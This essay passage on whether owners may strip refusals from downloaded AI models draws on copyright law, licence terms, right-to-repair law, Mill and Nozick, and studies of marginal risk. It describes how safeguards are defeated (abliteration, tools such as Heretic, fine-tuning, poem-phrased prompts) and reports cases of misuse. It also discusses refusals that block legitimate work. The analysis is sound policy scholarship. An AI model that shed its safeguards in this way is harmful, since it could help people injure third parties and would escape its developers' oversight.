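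The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sorts AI guardrails into three groups: filters outside the model, hidden instructions added to the user's prompt, and alignment training, which teaches the model to refuse some requests. The law protects a lock only if it "effectively controls access to a work", meaning that users must supply something, such as a password or a decryption key, to get in. Guardrails have no such requirement, since anyone can type almost any prompt and receive an answer. The bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs usually favour strong legal protection for locks, but they too argued that getting round a guardrail gives a user no more access to the copyrighted work than before.

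The Register also considered fine-tuning, the further training used to make many uncensored models. She thought a section 1201 claim against it would face several difficulties. For one, researchers had found that further training on harmless examples can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, and a safeguard that fails this easily is unlikely to count as an effective lock.

The Register applied this reasoning only to hosted services, because nobody had shown that section 1201 hindered research on models that people run themselves. One study in the record found that outside researchers concentrated on Meta's models because they could test them locally without losing an account. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Register on exemptions, agreed with her about most of the research but thought that certain prompts could fall under the ban. Her view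 also does not bind the courts. Ritti (2024) reports in *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions* that the Office called section 1201 "ill-suited" to settling fundamental policy questions about new technologies.

An older court case also supports owners. The printer company Lexmark used a chip to make its printers reject other companies' toner cartridges, and sued Static Control, which made chips that imitated Lexmark's. In 2004 a federal appeals court rejected Lexmark's section 1201 claim over the printer's software, because anyone who had bought the printer could read that software from its memory. The judges compared Lexmark's chip to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has none. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can likewise read every number in the file, and the model's refusals do nothing to prevent this. A person who removes the refusals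 with Heretic therefore probably doesn't break section 1201, and if a court ruled so directly, no exemption would be needed.

### Sold goods and licensed files

Lexmark also tried patent law. It sold some cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. Other companies bought the empties, defeated the chip, refilled the cartridges and resold them. Lexmark sued one of these resellers and lost at the Supreme Court in *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc.* (2017). The Court held that selling a product ends the seller's patent rights in that item, whatever restrictions the seller attaches, a rule lawyers call exhaustion. It traced the rule to a hostility towards restrictions on resale that the English judge Edward Coke recorded in the seventeenth century.

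The ruling fits Hartford's intuition about toasters and knives well. Once the buyer has paid, the seller can't use patent law to control what the buyer does with the product. But Lexmark could keep putting chips in its cartridges, as long as it didn't sue buyers under its patents for what they did next. Justia's case summary, *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc* (2017), adds that a seller may still be able to enforce a restriction as a contract against the customer who agreed to it.

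Exhaustion also depends on a sale. The *Federal Circuit Patent Bulletin* reproduces the Court's explanation that a licence transfers permission and not title, so the patent holder may grant as much or as little permission as it likes. Copyright law similarly gives rights to the owner of a copy, who may resell it and, if it is a computer program, adapt it where that is essential to using it. Software companies avoid these rules by stating that their products are "licensed, not sold".

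American courts often accept a software company's claim that it licenses copies of its programs rather than selling them. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a man had resold used copies of Autodesk's design software on eBay. A federal appeals court held that Autodesk's customers had never owned their copies, so they could not pass ownership on to him. The court considered whether the company called the deal a licence, whether it significantly restricted transfer, and whether it imposed notable restrictions on use. Someone can therefore own a disc without owning the copy of the program on it.

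### Tractors, phones and the right to repair

Manufacturers can use software locks to keep control of the devices they sell, even without copyright or patent claims. A modern tractor may slow down or stop when a sensor detects a fault, and some repairs need a dealer's software to complete. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, with Illinois and Minnesota, sued the tractor maker Deere, alleging that it unlawfully kept fully working repair software from farmers and independent mechanics. Deere denied wrongdoing. Phone makers use parts pairing, which ties a component to one handset by its serial number. If a repair shop fits a genuine screen or battery from an identical phone, some features may stop working.

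Legislators have responded with right-to-repair laws, which require manufacturers to give owners and independent shops the same parts, tools and manuals that the manufacturers' own repairers use. By September 2026 such laws for consumer electronics had taken effect in at least seven American states, including California, New York and Texas. Colorado has had one for farm equipment since 2024. Oregon went further than most and banned manufacturers from using parts pairing to disable working components. An EU directive that member states had to apply from July 2026 requires manufacturers to repair certain products after the guarantee ends, and restricts software that obstructs repair.

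Repair laws offer supporters of owner sovereignty some encouragement, because legislators in states with very different politics decided that owning a machine should include being able to fix it, even when the manufacturer would rather control repairs. But repair means restoring a device to working order. A model that refuses to write malware is working as its developer intended, so removing the refusal is modification, which these laws mostly don't cover.

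The farmer is also in a much worse position than the model owner. She has paid a large sum for a tractor, she can't replace it overnight, and her crop may spoil while she waits for a dealer. Someone whose model refuses a request can download another in an hour, usually for free. The part of repair law that deals with manuals and tools is a better comparison for models. Meta and Google have published base versions of many Llama and Gemma models alongside the assistants, which gives builders the kind of starting point Hartford wants.

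### Schoen's owner override

Two decades before Heretic, Seth Schoen worked out what it would mean to keep a computer's protections while letting its owner overrule them. Schoen was a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online. Microsoft and a group of hardware companies were planning a set of security features called trusted computing, and Schoen (2003) examined each one in *Trusted Computing*.

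He approved of most of them. One would stop programs from reading each other's memory, another would hide typing and screen contents from spying software, and a third would store secrets so that only the right program on the right machine could open them. He objected to remote attestation, in which a chip in the computer produces a signed certificate identifying the software that is running. The certificate contains a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software but doesn't show whether the alteration was good or bad. The computer can send this certificate to a website or company that asks for it.

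Attestation helps an owner whose computer has a virus, because a bank could notice the change to the software and withhold private data. But it also reveals changes the owner made on purpose, so a website could refuse everyone who uses a rival browser, or a publisher could refuse to send a film to any player that allows copying. Owners could decline to send the certificate, but if enough services demanded one, declining would shut them out. Schoen's main objection was that the design treated a computer's owner as just another attacker.

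His remedy, which he called Owner Override, would let an owner who was physically present at the computer send a certificate describing software other than what was actually running. Only the owner could authorise this, so a virus couldn't do it. Other people would therefore learn of changes made without the owner's knowledge, but not of changes the owner wanted to keep private.

Schoen specified that if a company owns the computers its employees use, the company, not the employees, would hold the override, so it could still control what they ran. Like Dolphin's promise of control to the system owner, his proposal gives more power to whoever holds the administrator's password.

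He also listed what people would lose. Game companies couldn't use attestation to stop cheats, and scientists who borrow spare computing power from volunteers couldn't be sure the results were genuine. Security rules meant to protect people from their own mistakes would stay hard to enforce. He judged these losses smaller than the benefits. Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* agreed that the override would remove most of the threat to owners and preserve most of the security. The industry group did not adopt the override. Schoen reported in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that its member companies had so far resisted. A post from Stanford CIS (2003) compared the override with a legal rule against misusing attestation. Its author was unsure which was better, but remarked that lawyers might tend to prefer the rule and technologists the override.

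Part of what Schoen feared has since happened on phones. Android apps can use a Google service to check whether a phone's software has been modified, and some banking apps and games won't run if it has. Owners are free to alter their phones but may lose services if they do.

The proposal fits the dispute over models because it would let an owner remove the limits that restrict him while keeping those that protect him from other people, such as limits that make the model ignore instructions hidden in a web page or decline a visiting child's request. An owner override for a model would keep all limits on by default and let the owner switch off whichever he chose after proving who he is. Abliteration is a crude substitute because it suppresses refusal for everyone who uses the model and, as Fafuła found, can change other behaviour too.

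However, the losses Schoen lists are cheating in games and spoiled calculations, and he didn't have to weigh an override that might help someone poison a crowd. His argument is strong where an owner's choice mainly affects that owner and the companies that want to control them, but it doesn't settle cases where strangers could get hurt.

### Locks that protect other people

Many colour copiers refuse to copy a banknote, or spoil the copy, when they detect a pattern of small rings that central banks print on many notes. Some image-editing programs, including Photoshop, use a separate detector that a group of central banks supplied to software companies. Owners lose very little, although the lock stops some lawful copying. American rules allow a colour picture of a banknote if it is one-sided and much larger or smaller than the real thing, so a teacher enlarging a note for a worksheet may be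 refused a legal copy. The benefit to others is difficult to measure because there is no record of people who give up on counterfeiting.

Many colour laser printers also add a faint grid of yellow dots to each page that encodes the printer's serial number and the time of printing. Schoen and others published a way to read one manufacturer's dots in 2005. The dots are more troubling for owners than a copier's refusal to copy a banknote, because an owner notices the refusal at once but can't see the dots without magnification and blue light.

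Vehicle emissions controls burden their owners much more. Filters and chemical treatment remove soot and nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust, and the engine's software may cut power if the equipment fails, so a faulty sensor can strand a truck driver or a farmer. Some owners remove the equipment to avoid breakdowns or gain power. The Clean Air Act forbids this, and the exemptions to section 1201 don't excuse it. In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that owners had done this to more than 550,000 diesel pickups over about a decade, which would release more than 570,000 tons of extra nitrogen oxides over the trucks' lifetimes. People downwind breathe that pollution. In January 2026 the Justice Department said it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' diagnostic systems, though civil penalties remained.

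Manufacturers can defeat such controls too. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars, without their owners' knowledge, to limit pollution during official tests and emit far more on the road. A safety lock controlled by the manufacturer protects other people only if someone checks the manufacturer.

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, used to program its drones not to take off near airports, prisons and other sensitive places. American law restricted many of these flights but did not require the software. The software also blocked people with permission to fly, including emergency crews, who had to ask DJI to unlock the area. In January 2025 DJI replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, saying that responsibility belongs to the operator. Days earlier, a small drone had punched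 a hole in the wing of a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and put it out of service. The collision happened under the old system, so removing the blocks did not cause it, but it is the kind of accident they were meant to prevent.

DJI's explanation is close to the fourth premise of the ownership argument, that responsibility falls on the user. That premise is more convincing for drones than for models because drone users are easier to trace. American regulators require most drones to broadcast an identification signal in flight, and investigators traced the Los Angeles drone to its pilot, who pleaded guilty. An uncensored model used at home sends no such signal.

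In 2026 legislators in California, New York and Washington introduced bills that would make 3D printers block the printing of guns and gun parts, to protect people from untraceable weapons. California's AB 2047, as introduced, would require printers sold in the state to carry approved detection software and make it a crime to disable that software. But a printer receives only instructions for moving a nozzle, and a gun part can look like a bracket, a pipe fitting or part of a toy. Strict software would block a lot of harmless printing, while lenient software would miss guns that somebody had redesigned or cut into pieces. Doctorow's objection to locking general-purpose computers applies here almost unchanged, since a hobbyist can also replace the printer's software. A printer's owner is allowed to break a lock that restricts which plastic she buys, but under California's bill she could be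 prosecuted for breaking one that looks for guns.

### What the Llama and Gemma terms permit

A model's licence determines what its developer may object to, and the terms vary widely even among models called "open". Meta's licence for its Llama models allows people to use, copy, alter and share them for free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users at a model's release need separate permission. Anyone who shares an altered version must include the licence and credit Llama. People own the changes they make, but Meta keeps its rights in the original, so the makers of Dolphin still depend on Meta's permission for the model underneath.

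Users must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which prohibits violence, fraud, weapons development and many other uses. For Llama 3.2 and Llama 4, the policy forbids intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. A person who abliterates Llama 4 breaks this rule even if she only wants help with a crime novel, and Meta may end her licence and require her to delete the files.

Google's terms for Gemma 3 and earlier versions forbid a list of uses, including attempts to get round safety filters, and require anyone who shares a copy to pass the restrictions on. Google also reserves the right to restrict use remotely, though it has no practical way to do this to a file on an offline computer. Gemma 4, released in April 2026, instead comes under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use the model for any purpose, modify it and resell it, provided they keep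 the notices. Removing its safeguards, as Weidmann said he did, doesn't breach that licence. Doing the same to Gemma 3 is much harder to reconcile with Google's terms. Other laws still apply to what anyone does with either model.

Someone who downloads Llama owns the disk that holds the weights but may not own the copy itself. Two of the three tests from the Autodesk case point towards a licence, because Meta calls the agreement one and restricts how people may use the model. The third points the other way, because Meta lets anyone pass copies on. Google doesn't significantly restrict the use or transfer of Gemma 4, so the downloader has most of what ownership would provide. Exhaustion adds little in either case. It would let someone sell a laptop with the model on it, but sending the file to a friend makes a new copy, which only the licence permits.

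All of this assumes that Meta and Google hold rights they can license. The U.S. Copyright Office noted in 2024 that nobody had conclusively determined whether copyright protects generative models. Copyright protects human creativity, but a computer calculates a model's weights automatically. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, the license terms would apply mainly as a contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who accepted Meta's terms to get the official files would probably be bound, but someone who downloaded a repackaged copy from a stranger without seeing any terms might not be.

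### Which kind of lock a refusal resembles

The toner chip, the paired screen and the exhaust software all stop a working device from doing something it could otherwise do, whereas a refusal is part of how the model responds. Owners with enough skill can retrain the model not to refuse. Still, owners experience a refusal as a lock, and its purpose depends on the request.

When a model refuses to write a love scene between adults, it protects no bystanders. The refusal mostly protects the developer's reputation, much as the toner chip protected Lexmark's income, although the developer doesn't earn more each time the model refuses. Refusing to help someone spread a poisonous gas protects strangers, as emissions controls do. The same training produces both kinds of refusal, so a person who removes refusals with Heretic usually removes some of each.

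| Lock | Who chose the rule | What stands in the way of an owner who removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexmark's toner chip | The manufacturer | Contract terms, if the buyer agreed to any |
| Banknote detection | Central banks, with manufacturers' agreement | Mainly technical difficulty; counterfeiting is a separate crime |
| Emissions controls | Congress and regulators | The Clean Air Act |
| DJI's former flight blocks | The manufacturer | Mainly technical difficulty; flying in closed airspace is a separate offence |
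| Gun detection in 3D printers | State legislators, if the bills pass | A criminal penalty, in California's bill |
| Refusals in Llama 4 | The developer | Licence terms |
| Refusals in Gemma 4 | The developer | Nothing in the licence |

Even when an AI model's refusal protects strangers, it lacks the public authority behind emissions controls. Regulators set a limit on nitrogen oxides that anyone can measure, and manufacturers and owners can challenge it in court. They have no such way to challenge a developer's rules on dangerous requests. Banknote detection causes few problems because it looks for one printed pattern that has almost no other use. Hugging Face's staff found that dangerous prompts have no such pattern.

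The closest match to a model's built-in refusals is DJI's old flight software. DJI chose the rule itself, partly to protect strangers and partly to protect its own standing. The rule stopped careless users much more reliably than determined ones, and it got in the way of people with good reasons to fly. DJI could at least unlock an area for a fire crew that proved its identity. The developer of a downloaded model can't do that, because it has no contact with the owner and the model can't check a typed claim. An owner with a legitimate purpose therefore has no one to ask, which is a real argument for letting him remove the refusal himself. For the same reason, nobody would notice if his purpose were illegitimate.

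## Harm to third parties as the limit of an owner's authority

Supporters of owner sovereignty rarely claim that owning a computer entitles someone to hurt strangers with it. Hartford holds users responsible for what they do with a model's output, and Nous Research wants its own models to refuse requests that would harm children. Critics go further and say that danger to other people justifies building refusals into the model, and that the owner ought to leave them in place. John Stuart Mill and Robert Nozick, whom defenders of personal freedom often cite, both limit what owners may do, but it takes a further argument to show that those limits justify a model that refuses its owner's requests.

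### Mill's poisons and Nozick's knife

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people, not for the adult's own good. This is the book's central idea, which philosophers call the harm principle. Mill doesn't think every harm to others justifies coercion. Someone who beats a rival to a job hurts him, but Mill thinks society should step in only if the winner used force, fraud or treachery.

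In the last chapter, Mill applies the principle to the sale of poison. He thinks a government could rightly ban poison if murder were its only use, but people also want it for useful purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers falls on them too. He accepts a warning label but rejects requiring every buyer to bring a doctor's certificate, which would always cost money and would sometimes make it impossible for honest buyers to get the poison. He prefers a register in which the seller would record the buyer's name and address, the time, the amount and the stated purpose, and might need a witness if there was no prescription. This would hinder honest buyers very little and make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

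Nozick, an American philosopher, thought a state should do little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts. Though he defended property more firmly than most writers, he remarked that owning a knife lets him leave it wherever he likes, except in your chest. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), he argues that if every other water hole in a desert dries up, the owner of the last one may not charge whatever he likes for a drink. He holds that the owner has no right to do so in these circumstances, not that the travellers' thirst overrides such a right.

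Property rights have never included a right to poison people, so a man loses none of them when the police stop him from poisoning his neighbours. This weakens Hartford's claim that a computer should do whatever its owner wants.

### The step from the owner to the tool

Mill and Nozick were writing about people. Nozick's knife has no mechanism that locks the blade near a chest, and his remark gives nobody a reason to add one. A critic who wants the model itself to refuse needs a longer argument:

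1. Owners have no right to use their property to do serious harm to others.
2. Some requests to a model would help its owner do such harm.
3. If punishing the act afterwards would not protect people well enough, it is right to build a limit into the tool, provided that honest owners lose little.
4. So a model should refuse those requests, even on its owner's computer.

Supporters of owner sovereignty can accept the first two steps and reject the premise about building a limit into the tool. Mill gives some support to both sides. He says that a private person, as well as an official, may stop someone who is evidently preparing a crime. A developer could use this to defend a model that refuses to help a man attack a hospital he has named. But Mill also thought that governments could abuse prevention far more easily than punishment, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier.

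The premise needs less support when a company acts on it than when a government does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that basic rights, for Nozick, are negative, meaning they forbid people to treat others in certain ways but don't oblige anyone to do things for them. On this view an owner has no right to an obedient model from Meta. A law that punished owners for removing refusals would be much harder to justify, because it would use force against people who might never harm anyone.

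The harm also has to be serious. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, imagines that driving, flying, mowing the lawn and manufacturing toasters release a pollutant whose only effect is to make people itch once a year. If every unwanted effect on someone's skin violated a powerful right, most industry and transport would be forbidden. Nozick saw this problem and answered that people may sometimes cross another person's boundaries if they pay compensation, but Sobel thinks this answer fails. The same problem arises with models. Teaching a model to write a persuasive letter slightly increases everyone's risk of fraud, and a rule against adding any risk would leave very little that a model could do.

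### When punishment afterwards is not enough

Some harms cannot be undone. According to a summary of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he counted compensation as full only if it left victims as well off, in their own judgement, as they were before, which is impossible for the dead. He added that if people could break each other's arms as long as they compensated the victims, everyone would live in fear, including those whose arms were never broken. But irreversible harm alone can't justify a built-in limit, because kitchen knives also kill people and nobody expects them to have one.

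Compensation also fails when nobody can find the culprit, as Nozick noted of people who hide their identity. Mill's register addresses this problem by letting the police trace poison to its buyer. A hosted AI service has something like a register, because the company knows the account and usually keeps the conversations. When a model runs offline, no one else has such a record. Many honest people choose a private model for that reason, so requiring a register would take away the privacy they wanted. Still, police can often solve a crime without knowing what software the criminal used. They can easily find a man who threatens his former wife, for example, though they may never catch a gang that attacks hospitals from abroad.

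The scale of the possible harm also matters. A poisoner with one bottle can kill a few people, but a fraudster with a model can send ten thousand pensioners a different letter each for little more than the cost of electricity. Scale also distinguishes publishing a model from using it privately. An owner who removes a model's refusals at home to finish a crime novel has affected nobody else, but uploading the altered copy gives it to strangers whose purposes are unknown. Mill called trade a social act because selling goods to the public affects other people, and the same is true of giving a model away. The harm principle therefore gives society more say over publishing an uncensored model than over making one.

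Finally, a limit built into the model does little good if the person can easily get the same help elsewhere. Refusing to answer a question protects nobody if any library has the answer, and only makes a curious person go and look it up.

### Marginal risk

Researchers call the extra danger that a technology adds its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it for open-weight models as the additional risk to society compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or another relevant baseline. They propose six steps for assessing a particular kind of misuse:

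1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add risk beyond that.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. They stress that this doesn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient by themselves to show that open-weight models had made society less safe.

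They examined two kinds of misuse themselves and reached very different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used free tools for this for years, no criminal was known to have succeeded with an open-weight model, and defenders could use the same methods with better access to their own systems. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, and by 2020 people had used a bot on the messaging app Telegram to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But an open-weight image model can be tuned to produce pictures of one particular woman, and people with no expertise can then use it on a phone or laptop.

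The judgement about software flaws is from February 2024, and models have since become much better at finding them. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, which may still be true. According to security researchers cited by WXXI News, companies that check their software with the strongest closed models may still have an advantage over attackers with open-weight ones. The judgement also didn't cover writing malware, which Kapoor and colleagues say needs a separate analysis.

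The answer also depends on which models are already available. Thousands of uncensored models are online, so one more owner who removes a model's refusals adds almost no risk. But the same reasoning would excuse every release after the first, however dangerous the total became. It fits the owner's decision better than the developer's, because a developer's more capable model may offer help that no existing model can. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

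### Four requests

Suppose an owner makes four requests. He asks for a chapter of a violent novel, an explanation of how explosives work to satisfy his curiosity, a sexual image of his neighbour, and malware to shut down a named hospital.

| Request | Harm principle | Limit on ownership (the knife) | Case for a refusal inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent novel | He may write it | Within his rights | None |
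| Curiosity about explosives | He may ask | Within his rights until he endangers others | Weak for general chemistry, stronger for working instructions |
| Sexual image of a neighbour | Clear harm if he shares it, disputed if he never does | Unclear | Strong |
| Malware aimed at a hospital | Others may stop him before he attacks | Outside his rights | Strong in principle, but the added help is uncertain |

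Writing the novel is an easy case because it harms no third party, so a refusal would hinder the writer and protect nobody. People can use fiction as a pretext for getting real instructions, but then the danger comes from the instructions, which a writer can almost always do without.

Curiosity about explosives is a harder case because the model can't determine the owner's purpose. Chemistry textbooks explain why some compounds are unstable, so refusing to explain it has little effect on risk. But fitting a plan to the materials in the owner's garage and correcting its mistakes could give a would-be bomber help he might not find elsewhere. Some of the danger is to the owner himself. Mill thought we should warn someone about an unsafe bridge and then let him choose whether to cross, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. By this standard, a model should warn an owner about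 risks to himself and then answer. But a model usually can't determine whether the person typing is fifteen or in despair, which is a reason for more caution than Mill's rule would otherwise allow.

Property rights don't clearly explain why an owner shouldn't make a sexual image of his neighbour without her consent. He uses his own computer and perhaps a photograph he took himself, and he never touches her body or belongings. The harm principle explains it better, at least once he shares the image. Even an image he keeps to himself is riskier than a private fantasy, because the file can leak and she has no way of knowing that it exists or asking him to delete it. Once it spreads, nobody can recover every copy. Kapoor and colleagues judged that models give considerable added help in making such images, and an honest owner loses very little if a model refuses to make them. For both reasons,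 the image is a better example of a justified limit than the more dramatic malware request.

An owner who names the hospital he wants to attack makes his purpose clear, so a refusal is easy to defend. But if he leaves out the name, his request may look exactly like one from the hospital's own security staff, who need to test their network. If the model refuses only when the crime is stated, careful criminals can still get its help, but refusing all similar requests would also block the staff.

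### Evidence of misuse

In the tests by the Financial Times and Alice, which The Irish Times published in May 2026, the altered Llama model gave the lethal dose of a poison, which the original had refused to do. This shows that the refusals were gone, but it is weak evidence of danger because toxicology references print lethal doses. The report doesn't give the number of prompts the testers tried or compare the answers with a web search, so it provides little evidence about marginal risk, the danger the model adds beyond existing sources.

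Google told the newspaper that the removal of refusals was a known problem for all open models and that it tests its own thoroughly before release. A person close to Meta said that the company withholds models it judges capable of catastrophic harm unless it finds enough ways to reduce the risk. By that account, Meta protects against the worst misuse mainly by deciding whether to publish a model, and only secondarily through the downloaded model's refusals.

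Reports of actual misuse are few. According to WXXI News, the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit group, reported that someone in a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for destroying an American building. WXXI also cites a report from Alice that a user on a crime forum who wanted help with scam calls was advised to try Heretic. Neither report mentions a resulting attack or fraud, or any useful help from the model, and WXXI calls this kind of evidence anecdotal. Private use leaves few traces, so the small number of reports isn't very reassuring.

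The evidence on child abuse imagery is much stronger. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove such material online, reported in January 2026 that it had found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse during 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The count doesn't show how many were made with altered models on private computers. Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 that such material could overwhelm the police. Each convincing fake may take up time that investigators need to find real children. None of the well-known makers of uncensored models defends this use.

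### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Governments and AI companies worry most about biological weapons, and researchers have directly measured how much help AI adds in this area. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

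The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. A higher share of people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and beginners had trouble recognising the errors.

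The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. The researchers had expected about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it, but so few succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

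Hong and colleagues say their result shouldn't be used as a worst-case estimate. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but they also gave beginners only four hours of training in using AI. The trial used hosted models with their safety classifiers switched off, so it measured how much capable models help, not the effect of removing refusals from a home model. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only a few months on Epoch AI's general index, so the best downloadable models have probably caught up with those in the trial. Still, a claim about marginal risk needs this kind of comparison, and such comparisons are mostly missing for other dangerous uses.

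### The owner's reply

Refusals get in the way of legitimate work, including work that protects people. Hugging Face's staff found this when hosted models wouldn't help them analyse an attack on their own systems. Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, told WXXI News that models without guardrails are useful for catching criminals and for security research, although his company also warns about them. Samuel Hunter, the counterterrorism researcher, said police might use one to simulate attacks. A law-abiding owner might add that she is being restricted because of other people's crimes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nozick's objection to imposing sacrifices on one person for the benefit of others, and a novelist whose request is refused might feel that this has happened to her. Her loss is small, and the developer took nothing that belonged to her. But a very large number of small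 losses can add up to a substantial one, and people who worry about misuse seldom count it.

Owners can also argue that the law already punishes the harmful act. Fraud and attacks on hospitals are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, and Mill thought punishment was less open to abuse than prevention. This argument is good for most uses of a model, since courts routinely handle most kinds of wrongs, but it is weak when the victims are dead or the courts cannot reach the culprits.

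Models that keep their refusals can also be misused. People have used popular hosted chatbots to plan mass violence and make sexual images of children, WXXI News reports, and some users have got past refusals by phrasing a request as a poem. Imperfect refusals can still prevent some harm, but they are especially weak in a downloaded model because the owner can remove them in minutes. They stop only people who don't bother to remove them. Those people might include a teenager who is angry with a classmate tonight and will have calmed down by tomorrow. If there are many like him, the refusals are worth having, but nobody has measured how many there are.

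Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models, is harder for an owner to undo. But Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that such a model might be "naive" and fail to notice when someone was using it for malicious purposes, The Irish Times reports.

### What each side has to prove

Anyone who defends a limit inside the model needs evidence, for each kind of request, that the model gives people help they could not easily get from a search engine or an existing uncensored model, that a refusal stops some of those who would cause harm, and that honest owners lose little. Showing that an altered copy answers a frightening question is not enough. The case for refusing to make sexual images of real people comes closest to meeting this standard, though even there the share of people a refusal would stop is unknown. The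 evidence on biology is uncertain, and the evidence on malware is too thin to settle the matter.

Owners can't rely on ownership alone, because property never included a right to injure others. When a harm is irreversible and the culprit is likely to escape, owners have to show either that the law would protect people well enough or that the model's refusal would make no real difference. The second claim is easier to defend when similar altered models are already widely available, and harder when a new model can do something that earlier ones couldn't.

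Neither side has enough evidence to settle every case, so much depends on who has the burden of proof. It seems reasonable to let this vary with the size of the possible harm. If the worst outcome of a request is an unpleasant story, the owner shouldn't have to prove anything. If a model made small frauds 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the police and banks could adapt. The same increase in the chance of a deliberate epidemic would be intolerable, and a developer with good reason to suspect it should act without waiting for a statistically significant result.

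## Owners who serve their model to other people

Many people use models they don't own, such as a tenant who types into her letting agency's chatbot or a boy on the family computer. Unlike a woman whose neighbour uses a model to make a sexual image of her, these downstream users deal directly with the model, but it follows someone else's instructions. The owner can tell it to avoid certain subjects or mislead users, and can keep everything they type.

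Supporters usually argue from the case of one person using a model on their own computer. Suppose instead that a letting agency downloads Dolphin, runs it on an office server and invites tenants to ask it about repairs. The agency owns the machine and may reasonably limit the model to that subject. But under the ownership argument, whoever uses the tool is responsible, which is a problem here because the agency and the tenant both use it. Cognitive Computations says that Dolphin's users are the originators of its output. If that applied to the tenant, a false answer about her deposit would be her own statement.

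A Canadian tribunal dealt with a similar question in February 2024. Air Canada's website chatbot had told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

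Owning a computer gives the agency authority over the machine, but the agency needs another reason to expect users to accept its rules. That reason depends on the kind of user.

| Downstream user | Where the owner's authority comes from | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | She chose the service and can go elsewhere | She can't see the system prompt |
| Employee | His employment contract | Refusing to use the tool may cost him his job |
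| Child | The parents' responsibility for raising him | It exists for his benefit and shrinks as he grows up |
| Partner | Whatever she has agreed to | She may be unable to leave, or unaware of the settings |

A mother may limit what her son reads on a library computer, just as she may on her own. Buying the family desktop gives a husband no additional right to read his wife's messages.

### Doctorow on owners and users

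Cory Doctorow discussed this conflict in *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing* (2012), a sequel to his talk defending owners against governments and manufacturers. He saw two arguments for letting owners control their computers, one from property rights and one from human rights. Both support the owner against a government or company, but they can conflict when someone else uses the computer. He used the term "property maximalism" for the view that owners may set any terms they like and that users who object should find another computer.

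One of Doctorow's objections is that owners' reason for overruling manufacturers also applies to the people who use the owners' computers. Programmers can't foresee every situation, and the person on the spot often knows better. But employees also know things that their IT department doesn't. Doctorow recalls that office workers risked being fired for bringing in the first personal computers, which later made their companies a great deal of money. A nurse whose hospital's model won't discuss a drug because the administrator forgot to allow it has much the same complaint as a novelist whose model refuses to write a murder.

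His harder cases involve people with little power:

- Religious parents pay for a child's hearing implants and ask for software that blocks blasphemy.
- An employer puts its own encryption keys on staff laptops and can then read messages that the browser marks as secure, including one from a worker's spouse about a terminal cancer.
- A man leases artificial legs that can walk themselves back to the lender if he misses a payment.

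Doctorow said such problems were mostly some way off, but he gave a real example. In 2006 a software dispute shut down a robotic garage in Hoboken, New Jersey, with customers' cars inside, until the garage's owners paid a bill they contested.

Doctorow didn't think users' wishes should always override owners'. Smart electricity meters that turn down heating at peak times can reduce coal use, but they work best if households can't overrule them. A lender who couldn't take back artificial legs might lease them only to people with money. Similarly, a company might offer a free chatbot only because it can restrict what people do with it. Doctorow pointed out that the law already balances the interests of owners and users in housing, where a landlord can't enter a tenant's home without notice.

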